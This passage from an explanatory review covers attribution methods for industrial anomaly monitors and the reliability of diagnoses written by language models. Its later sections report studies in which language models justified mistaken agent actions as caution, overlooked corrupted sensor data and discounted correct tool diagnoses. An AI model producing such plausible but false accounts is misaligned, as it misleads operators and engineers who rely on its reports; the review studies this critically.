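The high error rates roughly match those of raw-error ranking on SWaT, and the medium ones roughly match those of the best combined method. Participants rated every list with a high error rate below the full list of 34 signals. By their ratings, a raw-error ranking that leaves signals out would be less useful than no filter. However, they preferred a list of ten signals that misses the right one 20% of the time to the full list, so they were willing to accept some errors in return for a shorter search.

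They disagreed about how much to show. Two generally wanted more information, while another thought a long list would take too much effort to investigate. One pointed out that the best length depends on how much work it takes to test each suspected sensor. A plant where an operator can check ten readings from the control room can use a longer list than one where each check means opening a machine.

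Several participants would use the ranking as a starting point, alongside control-system logs and written procedures. Three complained that their existing detectors raised too many false alarms, and two said alerts had too little context to trace the cause.

The survey had seven participants, which is too few to determine the right length for a list, since one person changing a rating by one point moves the average by 0.14. Most of them worked in security or engineering, and the only one with "operator" in their title supervised operators of unmanned vehicles. The survey also included the error rate of each list, which reviewers in a plant usually don't have, and no participant had to use a wrong ranking to find a fault.

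In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) followed this up by interviewing 18 practitioners who protect such systems. Many struggled to diagnose alarms, which suggests that they need help locating causes. The obstacles to adopting AI included low trust in vendors' technology and limited data collection. Limited data collection could rule out the best use of attribution, because a plant that doesn't store its readings can't rerun the method later with better timing. In a 2024 poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, the same researchers also listed regulatory requirements as an obstacle.

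### The same method at a different plant

Accuracy can vary widely between plants, as a newer study found. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, tested SHAP, LEMNA and LIME with an LSTM monitor on the two water testbeds. They averaged each attribution over the 50 time steps after detection. On SWaT, SHAP and LEMNA each ranked the right signal first about 6% of the time and in the top five about 20%. On WADI, for attacks on a single signal, both ranked it first about 70% of the time. LIME never ranked the right signal first on either testbed.

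The WADI figures leave out multi-signal attacks, but that doesn't explain the gap, because SHAP did better on SWaT's multi-signal attacks, at 10%, than on SWaT's attacks overall. WADI has only nine single-signal attacks, so a few easy cases could account for much of its high score. A plant shouldn't assume that an attribution method will be as accurate on its own equipment as it was elsewhere, even at a similar plant.

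Avdalović and colleagues also proposed a new method, which fits a formula with an extra term for each pair of signals, because a pump and a pressure sensor may be informative together when neither stands out alone. On SWaT's multi-signal attacks, it ranked a correct signal first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA, but that result comes from only eight detected attacks. On WADI, the new method's top-ranked signal was correct 53% of the time, compared with 56% for SHAP.

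### Are manipulations a fair substitute for faults?

Deliberate manipulations of a sensor's signal can stand in for some real faults when testing attributions. A level sensor that sticks at a high value gives the controllers the same false information as an attacker who sends that value, so they respond in the same way. The University of Glasgow's *Data Driven Anomaly Detection and Explainability* notes that a system fault can produce effects indistinguishable from those of an advanced attack. Manipulations also have a big advantage over work orders, because the researchers know exactly which signal changed and when.

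They are a much weaker substitute for faults in the machinery itself. When someone manipulates a sensor, that sensor is the one right answer, and it is among those the attribution ranks. When a cooling line becomes partly blocked, as in the pump example, no sensor is at fault. An engineer might choose the flow sensor as the right answer because it is closest to the blockage, or accept the bearing temperature because it leads the crew to the right pump. The measured accuracy would depend on that choice, and some faults may have no sensor nearby.

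Most of the manipulations were also sudden, while fouling and wear develop slowly. Fung and colleagues tried gradual manipulations in the chemical simulator, raising a sensor's value a little at each step. They compared five cases that all three neural networks detected in both sudden and gradual form. With the LSTM, detection took an average of 174 seconds for the sudden manipulations and 1,090 for the gradual ones. LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.072 to 0.634, which is worse than the expected score of a random order. The AvgRank of raw error rose only from 0.087 to 0.113.

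Five cases are too few to show which method is best for slow faults, but they are a good reason not to choose a method based on its results on sudden changes. LEMNA was the most accurate single method with well-timed data, but it could still be a bad choice for a plant whose main problem is gradual fouling.

False alarms would lower the accuracy that reviewers experience. Fung and colleagues scored only alarms that occurred during a manipulation, and Avdalović and colleagues removed false alarms before measuring attribution. In a plant, a false alarm also comes with a ranking, and the top-ranked signal isn't faulty. If half of a monitor's alarms are false and its top-ranked signal is right for 30% of the real ones, a reviewer who goes straight to that signal will find the fault there in 15% of alarms.

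## Can an explanation be true to the model and wrong about the machine?

Yes, an explanation can be wrong about the machine even when the attribution method works perfectly. On the four-sensor pump, bearing temperature did account for 73% of the score, but the blockage was in the cooling line. The tests with manipulated signals couldn't distinguish this kind of mistake from an attribution that misdescribes the model, because they measured only how high the changed signal ranked. A better attribution method can describe the model more accurately, but it can't supply information about the machine that the model lacks.

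### What raw signals can reveal

An explanation may or may not be faithful, and may or may not be correct about the machine, so there are four combinations.

| Faithful? | Correct about the machine? | Example | What the raw signals show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An explanation singles out a dead sensor on a truck | A flat line, while a related signal still moves |
| Yes | No | A ranking puts bearing temperature first on a pump with a blocked cooling line | A hot bearing, and low cooling flow if the reviewer opens that trend |
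| No | Yes | A display highlights a leaking steam generator but hides another system that influenced the model | Signs of the leak, but nothing about what the display hides |
| No | No | LIME ranks motor current first on a compressor with a leaking valve, although the model reacted to falling pressure | Normal motor current and low pressure |

The pump and the compressor are invented, and the steam generator display is the filtered Korean one. The truck is a real case from Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues (2025), *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. Two of the truck's 11 signals normally move together (correlation 0.99), but one had gone flat. The explanation showed how that signal would have to change for the alarm to clear, and the changed signal followed the other one again (correlation 0.93). The researchers concluded that the sensor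 was broken. A reviewer could have confirmed this by plotting the two signals.

Raw signals are evidence about the machine, so they can show that an explanation points to the wrong part of it, but not which inputs the model used. If two explanations both rank bearing temperature first and only one is faithful to the model, a reviewer sees the same trends for both.

To test faithfulness, someone has to rerun the model. On the pump, replacing the bearing temperature with its expected value would lower the score from 22 to 6, under the threshold of 15, if the other expected values stayed fixed. Replacing the cooling flow would lower it only to 21. The ranking therefore describes the score well. Srinivasan and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their explanations. The suggested changes cleared the alarm in 1,338 of 1,350 cases on the truck data, but in only about two-thirds of cases on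 data from a water-pump test rig.

Reviewers should also be careful about rejecting a model because an odd sensor ranks highly. Suppose a bearing is 20°C above its yearly average on a hot day, and the weather explains 15°C of that. A sensible model subtracts the outdoor temperature and gets a score of 5. SHAP would then give the bearing +20 and the outdoor thermometer −15. A reviewer who sees the outdoor thermometer in second place may decide the model is confusing weather with faults, when it is removing the effect of the weather. Statisticians call an input like the outdoor thermometer a suppressor variable.

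### Duplicate sensors have two valid answers

SHAP can give different shares for the same model and the same readings, depending on how it treats missing information. With two sensors, the Shapley formula from the first section becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the readings in $S$ are known. Most models can't run with a reading missing, so the software has to fill in something.

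Suppose a model's output is the reading of sensor 1, and sensor 2 always matches sensor 1. Both now read 10 units above normal. Interventional SHAP replaces a missing reading with its normal value, whatever the other sensor shows. Conditional SHAP replaces it with the value that the known readings imply.

| Known readings | Output, interventional | Output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
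| Sensor 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The two versions disagree only when sensor 2 alone is known. Interventional SHAP does not use the link between the sensors, so it leaves sensor 1 at normal, while conditional SHAP uses the link to set sensor 1 to 10 as well. Interventional SHAP therefore gives sensor 1 a value of ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 0) = 10 and sensor 2 a value of 0. Conditional SHAP gives sensor 1 a value of ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 5, and sensor 2 also gets 5.

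Interventional SHAP shows which sensors the model uses, while conditional SHAP shows which readings predict the score. The model doesn't use sensor 2, so unplugging it wouldn't change the score, but a reading from either sensor predicts the score.

Either version can mislead a reviewer. Someone who sees a share of zero for sensor 2 may assume that the sensor is normal, although it is also reading 10 units high. The equal split is probably more dangerous, because it suggests that the model checks one sensor against the other, when the model cannot detect a failure of sensor 1. A plant should therefore find out which version its monitor uses.

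Both versions have technical problems. Interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of readings that never occur, such as one duplicate sensor reading high while the other reads normal, and a neural network's output there may be meaningless. Conditional SHAP needs an estimate of how all the sensors are related, and that estimate can be wrong.

### When methods disagree

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. Kundu and Hoque (2023), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance is Not Enough*, trained models to estimate the remaining useful life of jet engines in a simulated NASA dataset. For one prediction by a neural network, SHAP's top three sensors were 9, 14 and 11, while LIME's were 12, 4 and 9, with only sensor 9 in common.

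The SHAP and LIME lists are more alike than they look from the numbers. In this dataset, sensors 9 and 14 both give the speed of the engine's core, and sensor 12 is fuel flow divided by the pressure that sensor 11 measures. The lists may differ partly because the two methods divide credit differently among related readings. Knowing whether the methods point to the same component would be more useful to a maintenance crew than knowing whether they list the same sensors.

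Kundu and Hoque built a trust score from four measures to choose between explanation methods. Fidelity is the share of the explanation's top sensors that are also the most important in the model. Identity measures whether identical cases get identical explanations, stability whether small changes in the readings change the explanation only slightly, and consistency whether repeated explanations of one case are similar. They rank the methods on each measure and combine the four rankings with a voting rule.

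The Borda count, one of the two voting rules tested, gives each method points for its place on each measure. In one batch of ten predictions, SHAP came first on fidelity, identity and consistency, and LIME came first on stability. Anchors, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule, came last on all four measures. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, SHAP gets 7, LIME 5 and Anchors 0.

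SHAP had the highest trust score most often, but LIME scored highest in several batches and Anchors in one. A screen that chose the method by trust score would sometimes switch methods between batches of predictions, which could confuse the people using it.

A bigger problem is that none of the four measures involves the engine. A fourth method that always named sensor 1, whatever the readings, would have perfect identity, stability and consistency. Even if it came last on fidelity, it would win the count for that batch by 9 points to SHAP's 8 (3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third). Every engine in this part of the dataset has the same fault, a worn high-pressure compressor, so the researchers could have checked which method pointed to it, but they didn't.

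Agreement between explanation methods doesn't show that they are right about the machine either. SHAP and raw error might both rank bearing temperature first on the pump. Both would be faithful because they describe the same model, but the crew would still replace a healthy bearing. Agreement can also be misleading about the model, since SHAP and LIME both run it on altered readings and may pick up the same meaningless outputs.

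In a later industrial comparison, *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2024) scored each explanation method against the model instead of counting the sensors the methods had in common. They simulated a steel mill with 42 variables and four kinds of fault. For each anomaly, they replaced 20 randomly chosen readings with typical values, measured how much the anomaly score changed, and repeated this 100 times. They then checked whether the changes matched the attributions of the replaced readings.

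SHAP was the most faithful method for all eight detectors. LIME did reasonably well on detectors built from decision trees but poorly on autoencoders, which were the best at finding faults, so it would be a poor choice for a plant that used the best detector. The test may favour SHAP, though, because both work by replacing groups of readings.

The study comes closest to checking explanations against the machine with its motor faults, which affected only one variable. SHAP's explanations of the autoencoders' alarms were more concentrated for these faults, as they should be. But the study measured concentration by entropy, which doesn't show whether SHAP attributed the alarms to the right variable.

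### What the impossibility results rule out

Some of these problems have no general solution. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves.

Suppose a monitor's only sensor measures bearing temperature, which is normally 60°C and is now 80°C. Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at 60°C to 20 at 80°C. Model B's score also starts at 0 but climbs to 30 at 75°C, then falls to 20 at 80°C. SHAP shares must add up to the difference between the current score and the normal one, so temperature, as the only input, gets 20 in both models. If the bearing cooled by one degree, A's score would fall and B's would rise. A reviewer who concludes from the 20 that cooling the bearing would lower the score is right about A but wrong about B.

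The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to explanation methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up as they do here, and linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the current readings. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to include shapes like B's, which is easily true of neural networks. LIME's weights don't have to add up, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but that isn't evidence that LIME works better.

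The result shows that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on every alarm. If the developer knows the model is linear, it can't have B's shape, and the inference is safe. An ordinary gradient can still show the effect of a very small change. A developer can also run the model again at 79°C and see whether the score falls. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then testing it directly with repeated runs. That seems like good advice for a plant, although the tests still only provide information about the model.

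Another impossibility result applies to duplicate sensors. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can at once be faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain it, and free of ties. They checked the proof with Lean, a computer proof checker.

Suppose a developer trains the same monitor twice, with different random starting points. One copy relies on sensor 1 and the other on its duplicate, sensor 2, and both work equally well. A faithful ranking of the sensors puts sensor 1 first for one copy and sensor 2 first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong for one of the copies. The only way to avoid both problems is to rank the two sensors as tied.

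The difference in credit can be large. For gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

between the favoured input and its near-duplicate, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the favoured sensor looks about 5 times as important, and at 0.99, like the two truck signals, about 50 times. Their experiments suggest a correction that makes the ratio smaller in practice.

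In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable importance rankings. These rankings describe a sensor's average importance over many cases, so the figure is more relevant to a plant that retrains its monitor every year and finds a new sensor at the top of the list, even though the plant itself may not have changed. It doesn't mean that 68% of alarms would come with an unstable explanation.

A developer can test whether the ranking of two sensors is stable by training the monitor five times. Suppose the difference in importance between the sensors is 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 in the five copies. The average is 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.09, which puts it only 0.65 standard errors from zero. Caraker and colleagues treat anything below 1.96 as unstable. Their remedy is to average the importance over at least 25 copies and report ties. A reviewer who is told that two sensors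 are tied can check both, which is better than relying on a ranking decided by chance.

### Right alarms for the wrong reasons

A monitor can also raise the correct alarm because of something irrelevant. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's gestures.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect using photographs of products on which people had marked the real defects. They scored three detectors on how well they separated good items from defective ones, and on how well a heatmap of each detector's reasons matched the marked defects. On bottles, an autoencoder scored 95 out of 100 for detection, but its heatmaps scored about 26 for matching the defects.

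One bottle had a large contamination in the middle. The autoencoder reconstructed the contamination fairly easily but had trouble with ordinary fine detail near the bottle's edge, which produced most of the anomaly score. The heatmap showed each pixel's squared error, the same measure used in a raw-error ranking. The alarm was right and the heatmap was faithful to the score, but the heatmap highlighted the edge instead of the contamination.

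Anyone looking at that photograph would have noticed the mismatch. The flaw in the 2024 inspection study was harder to see. In that study, a better way of resizing the images made a detector miss far more defects. Its heatmaps mostly marked the real defects but also gave some credit to the background, and Kauffmann and colleagues had to average the frequency breakdown over all the defective test images to trace that credit to fine detail. An inspector who looked at ordinary heatmaps one at a time would probably have trusted the detector more.

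Standard testing didn't expose the flaw either. Across five kinds of product, the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92 with the original resizing and 0.80 with the better one. The score for PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

The explanation led to a repair. The researchers blurred each picture slightly to remove the fine detail before passing it to the simpler detector, and the score with the new resizing rose to 0.93. Exposing the flaw took specialists with a particular kind of explanation and many examples, so this is a job for the model developer rather than an operator judging one alarm.

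Sensor data could easily have the same problem. If a vibration monitor relies on electrical noise from an old recorder to detect faults, it may start missing them when the plant installs a recorder with less noise. A sensible precaution would be to run recordings of past faults through the new recorder's filter before the plant relies on it.

### Is a simpler monitor the answer?

One response is to use a monitor that people can understand directly. If the model is a short formula or a small decision tree, nobody needs a separate explanation that might misdescribe it. A monitor based on physics has the further advantage that its parts correspond to parts of the machine.

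Such a monitor could handle the blocked cooling line. The heat that water carries away from a bearing is

$$Q = \dot{m}\,c\,\Delta T,$$

where $\dot{m}$ is the flow, $c$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (4.2 kJ), and $\Delta T$ is how much the water warms. Suppose 0.10 kg of water normally flows past each second and warms by 10°C, which removes 4.2 kW. If a blockage cuts the flow to 0.08 kg per second and the water warms by 12.5°C, the heat is still 4.2 kW. The bearing is producing no more heat than usual, so the trouble is in the cooling. If the flow were still 0.10 kg and the water warmed by 12.5°C, the heat would be 5.25 kW, and the bearing would be the better suspect. The raw-error ranking couldn't make this distinction.

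The main objection to a physics-based monitor is that it can find only the faults its designers thought to include. This one also needs a flow meter and two thermometers on the cooling line, and it has to allow for changes in speed and load, which alter the heat from a healthy bearing. Writing and maintaining formulas for hundreds of machines is expensive, whereas an autoencoder needs only data from normal operation.

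Simpler models may also miss more. In the steel mill simulation, the best autoencoder found 74% of the anomalies, and the best other detector by F1 score found 45%. For motor faults, the figures were 89% and zero. But Jakubowski and colleagues didn't choose the other detectors for being easy to understand, so the gap doesn't measure how much detection is lost by using an interpretable model. They also generated the data from known equations for rolling steel. A monitor that used those equations might have done very well, but the study didn't include one.

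A model that people can read may still mislead them. While duplicate sensors agree, the formulas $x_1$, $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ give the same score. An engineer reading the third could reasonably think that a high reading on sensor 2 is a good sign. If sensor 1 then drifted up by one unit on its own, the score would rise by 3 under the third formula, compared with 1 under the first. Kundu and Hoque also cite a study of the same jet engine data in which an interpretable model gave different explanations for similar cases. The three-sensor monitor that never ranked its faulty sensor first used a single readable rule.

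The case for physics-based formulas is therefore stronger than the case for simplicity alone. Where a fault is well understood, expensive and covered by suitable sensors, a plant should probably monitor it with a formula like the heat balance and use a neural network for everything else. When the network raises an alarm about a hot bearing, the reviewer can check the heat balance before deciding whether to order a new bearing.

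## Are explanations written by language models more likely to mislead?

Explanations written by language models may be more likely to mislead, but no plant study has settled the question. A fair test would give reviewers the same right and wrong diagnoses, some as text and some as charts, and count the reviewers' wrong decisions. Researchers have mostly tested the models rather than the people who read their explanations. Those tests still give reason to worry, because the models often write convincing reasons for wrong conclusions. Charts, by contrast, leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

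### From an alarm to a written diagnosis

A program collects the alarm, the attribution, recent readings and any manuals or work orders that look relevant. It combines them with instructions for the answer into a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The model then describes the probable fault and what to do about it.

Some designs give the model a narrow task. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), GPT-5 turns SHAP shares into sentences for the operators of a grinding machine, while separate software chooses the recommended settings. The model has far more freedom in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025). Its prompt assigns it the role of a chief reliability engineer with 25 years of experience and includes a rule-based diagnosis, measurements and plots. The model then gives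 a final verdict, which can overrule that diagnosis.

A language model's explanation may look like a finished engineering report. An example in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026) gives a boiler's supply temperature as 15.2°C too high, lists a failing pump or a blocked heat exchanger as possible causes, and predicts four to six hours of downtime. The temperature is a measurement, but a reader can't tell where the downtime estimate came from. Five maintenance engineers accepted 82% of such recommendations over 20 incidents. This rate doesn't show whether the recommendations were correct, since engineers who believed everything would have accepted 100%.

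In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026) checked the facts in their system's answers about a screw-placing robot before 20 people rated those answers. The ratings therefore cover only how well the answers were presented.

### Where the errors enter

On the pump with the blocked cooling line, bearing temperature accounts for 73% of the anomaly score. A language model might write that the alarm is "mainly due to high bearing temperature", which is true of the score. It might then call the bearing the cause of the alarm and recommend replacing it, even though every number in the text is still correct.

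The documents given to a model can also be wrong for the question. Walker and colleagues asked a language model what a CWS is in a nuclear plant and what its main parts are. At Salem, CWS stands for circulating water system, which includes the pumps that VIPER monitors. With no documents to consult, the model described a "condensate water system". When the researchers deliberately supplied text about a different system with the same initials, the model described a criticality warning system, including detectors and an evacuation alarm. With the relevant technical report, it correctly described the circulating water system. The researchers tested only one question, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is.

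Even the right records may be out of date. Another question was whether to report a fish found in the pumps' debris racks. Using work orders from 2010 and 2011, the model answered that Atlantic sturgeon weren't endangered and so weren't reportable. Its answer included a warning that its information ended in 2011. The records supported the answer, but Salem is on the Delaware River, and in 2012 the US government listed the population that includes the river's sturgeon as endangered.

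Walker and colleagues also asked a model that reads images to describe VIPER's diagnosis screen. On the screen, DT means differential temperature, the water's temperature rise, but the model expanded it as "Decision Tree". It also skipped one panel and invented another. The researchers caught the invented panel but marked the part containing "Decision Tree" as correct, which shows that a fluent mistake can get past people who know the system well.

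### Good reasons for wrong answers

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel et al., 2026) tested whether language models can choose the right maintenance action when a rule raises an alarm. Its 6,690 multiple-choice questions came from 118 expert-written rules for equipment such as chillers, boilers and pumps. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 74%. Nine practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of the questions, so a language model may well be right about something the reviewer doesn't know.

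Five experts then rated 27 written rationales from a weaker model, Mistral Large, which answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The ratings were mostly favourable. The experts agreed only weakly (kappas of 0.22 to 0.28), though one unusual rater caused much of the disagreement.

In one case, a pump's pressure was more than 4 psi from its target while its motor drive stayed at the day's average output. The model used every reading it was given but misinterpreted the most important one, treating the steady output as a sign of stable operation and attributing the problem to the pressure sensors. An expert rejected this rationale, scoring it 2 out of 10, because the steady output was the symptom. The drive should have been changing speed to correct the pressure, and it may have been stuck in manual mode.

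De Silva and colleagues tested whether models use the conditions at all by reversing the greater-than and less-than signs in the rules and adding "none of the above" to the answer options. The original action no longer followed, so "none of the above" was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63% of the time and the correct answer 21% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose the correct answer more than 24% of the time.

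This is strong evidence that the models were recognising familiar rules instead of checking them. It is less clear what this means for a reviewer, because a rule with reversed signs wouldn't normally raise an alarm, and the experts never rated rationales for the reversed questions. But a real monitor can have a badly set rule or a faulty sensor, and a model that doesn't check the condition is unlikely to detect either.

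*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) lists ways a well-formed explanation can be false. Their software agent tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation, while a language model explained each step in one sentence. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model in turn.

The researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten hourly steps. The agent's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts, and none of the 30 explanations mentioned a problem. The explanations were faithful to the agent's estimate, but the estimate was wrong. The drift was only slightly larger than the agent's usual error of about 403 megawatts, and each explanation covered a single step. A simple statistical check might also have missed the drift, but the researchers didn't run one.

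For each model, they also picked 20 steps where the agent had moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, even though its second-choice action would have moved it in the right direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19. The explanations gave the correct megawatt figures but presented the mistakes as caution about cost or as smoothing out demand.

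The prompt encouraged this by asking why the agent had chosen the action, which assumes there was a good reason. Asking whether the action was justified might give better results, but the researchers haven't tested that. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so newer models may do better. The models wrote false justifications in 80–95% of cases, but Raval and colleagues state that they tested no operators, so nobody knows how many readers would have believed them.

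### When the model ignores a correct tool

A language model that receives a diagnosis from another tool can repeat a wrong diagnosis or reject a right one. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, measured both mistakes on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant.

Seven language models each diagnosed 150 simulated runs, choosing between normal operation and five faults. They worked first from a summary of the readings alone, then with a conventional classifier's diagnosis added. In 295 of the 1,050 cases, the classifier was right and the language model's first answer was wrong. In 99, the language model's first answer was right and the classifier was wrong.

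| What made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Correct tool results missed | Correct first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% | – | – |
| Language model with the tool's diagnosis | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| The same, told to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| The same, also shown its own first answer | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Tool alone | 83.3% | – | – |

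The tool helped the language models, but the plant would have done better with the tool alone. Always picking the correct answer when either the model or the tool had it would have scored 92.8%, so the models had useful information, but it usually didn't improve the final answer. Showing a model its own first answer made it less likely to change that answer. This could matter in a chat window, where earlier answers normally stay in the conversation.

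The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the tool's corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the tool was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers but accepted none of the 15 corrections it was offered. A plant that replaces one model with another could therefore go from accepting the tool's errors to rejecting its corrections, or the reverse.

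The size of the gap may not carry over to real plants. Kim chose a tool that disagreed with the language models often enough to study, and the prompt described the tool's diagnosis as not being physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it. The models also returned only a label, so the study doesn't show how they would have justified it in writing. But a reviewer who sees only the language model's text could miss a correct diagnosis from the tool, so the screen should show the tool's own result beside the text.

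Better evidence can make a model harder to mislead. Kim replaced a general summary of bearing vibration recordings with one that included the frequencies associated with each fault. The model then abandoned correct answers in response to wrong advice less often, by about 25 percentage points on average. Regrouping the chemical plant's readings by subsystem, which added no new physical information, had no clear benefit.

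### Checking a diagnosis claim by claim

One way to stop good writing from hiding a bad claim is to take the text apart. VIPER's developers tested software that splits an answer into single facts and looks for support for each in a reference document. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{facts that the reference supports}}{\text{all facts in the answer}} .$$

The checker makes mistakes too. Walker and colleagues compared two checkers with human judgement, and people disagreed with about 23 of every 100 facts that the better one marked as supported. In a later test on the differences between two plants' cooling systems, it passed nine of 15 answers, including four that people had judged wrong.

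VIPER colours supported sentences green and neutral ones yellow, but leaves sentences that contradict the reference uncoloured. The most important warning therefore looks like ordinary text. A developer could fix this by colouring contradictory sentences red.

Checking a claim against a document is also a weaker test than checking it against data from the machine. Each claim in a diagnosis should be paired with the signal or record that could prove it wrong. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies claims about failures in computing systems by whether the evidence supports them, contradicts them or is insufficient. The same three verdicts work for claims about the pump.

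Suppose a language model writes: "The bearing is 4 standard deviations hotter than expected and accounts for 73% of the anomaly score. Cooling flow is normal. Wear is making the bearing produce extra heat. A new bearing fixed the same problem in March, so order a replacement."

| Claim | Signal or record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bearing is 4 standard deviations too hot | Actual and expected temperature trends | Supported |
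| It accounts for 73% of the score | The monitor's errors: 16 of 22 | Supported |
| Cooling flow is normal | Flow meter: 1 standard deviation low | Insufficient |
| The bearing is producing extra heat | Heat balance: 4.2 kW, the usual amount | Contradicted |
| A new bearing fixed this in March | Work order: "bearing replaced", with no cause or later reading | Insufficient |

The recommendation depends on the fourth claim, the one the evidence contradicts, so a reviewer with time for only one check should check that claim. Software can check the first two claims immediately, but checking the fourth requires the sensors for a heat balance, and checking the fifth may require someone who remembers the job in March.

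An average score would hide this. Two of the five claims are supported, so the score would be 40%. If the model added three harmless facts, such as the time of the alarm, the score would rise to 63% (five of eight), but the advice would be just as bad.

Bi and colleagues tested their system on 66 real incidents. It scored 57.7 for its final answers, compared with 51.0 for a similar system that didn't keep these records. It also reached a diagnosis in slightly fewer cases, 62 instead of 65. That is acceptable if the evidence in the other cases was too weak, but a control room still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

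*AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates claim checking for photographs of products. Its software extracts up to three claims from an explanation: whether the product is defective, what type of defect it has and where the defect is. It then compares these claims with labels people have already made. The paper calls the result faithfulness, but it measures whether the explanation is correct about the product.

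An explanation with the right verdict scores 1 if it contains no wrong details, 0.5 if either the defect type or the location is wrong, and 0.25 if both are. This rewards vagueness, since "there is a defect" scores 1, but that answer gets only 0.5 on a separate completeness score.

The human-rated set contains 640 explanations. On the part used for the main comparison, the software's scores had a correlation of about 0.94 with the experts' ratings. The correlation was only about 0.52 for a language model that judged explanations without knowing the right answer. A second language model is therefore a poor substitute for the right answer, which nobody in a plant has when the alarm goes off. Claims that the labels don't cover, such as the number of defects, also go unchecked.

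### Limiting the text to verified results

Another approach is to restrict what the language model can write about. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim did this at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States with a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID (*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, 2024).

PRO-AID uses equations that should hold in a healthy plant, such as a heat balance that links several sensors. A fault breaks some of these equations, and PRO-AID identifies the fault from which ones are broken. An ordinary program then gives GPT-4 the list of possible faults, the broken equations and the diagnosis. GPT-4 explains the diagnosis and answers questions about it.

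The researchers tested it on a loop of liquid sodium, where operators added 10°C to the reading of one thermocouple. About a minute later, several equations failed in a pattern that matched a fault in only that thermocouple. GPT-4 named the right sensor and explained that other faults would have broken different equations. *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, in the trade publication Enlit World, quotes a press release stating that the design "acts to eliminate hallucinations", meaning statements that a language model makes up.

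That goes well beyond the evidence, which covers one artificial fault and includes no error rate or test of operators. The published answers also have gaps. When asked why it had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9. The diagnosis was F6, so the answer didn't mention F5. An operator reading it couldn't tell whether the system had no F5 or the answer had left it out.

GPT-4 also had more freedom in interpreting statistics from individual sensors. For a healthy thermocouple, it reported a rising average and less consistent readings, then correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally. But it had treated a more sudden version of the same signs as evidence of a fault in the other thermocouple. An operator would have struggled to tell how GPT-4 distinguished normal changes from signs of a fault.

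Limiting the text also can't fix a mistake in the tool. If an equation is wrong, or the real fault isn't on the list, the language model will write a clear explanation of the wrong diagnosis. It will also put a misleading attribution, such as the pump's ranking, into clear prose.

The approach is still worthwhile because it removes some errors and makes the others easier to trace. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) found that the behaviour of a system deployed for company maintenance depended more on the selection of evidence and the rules in the prompt than on the choice of language model. A plant can control both, although an explanation that complies with every rule can still be wrong about the machine.

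### Is text worse than a chart?

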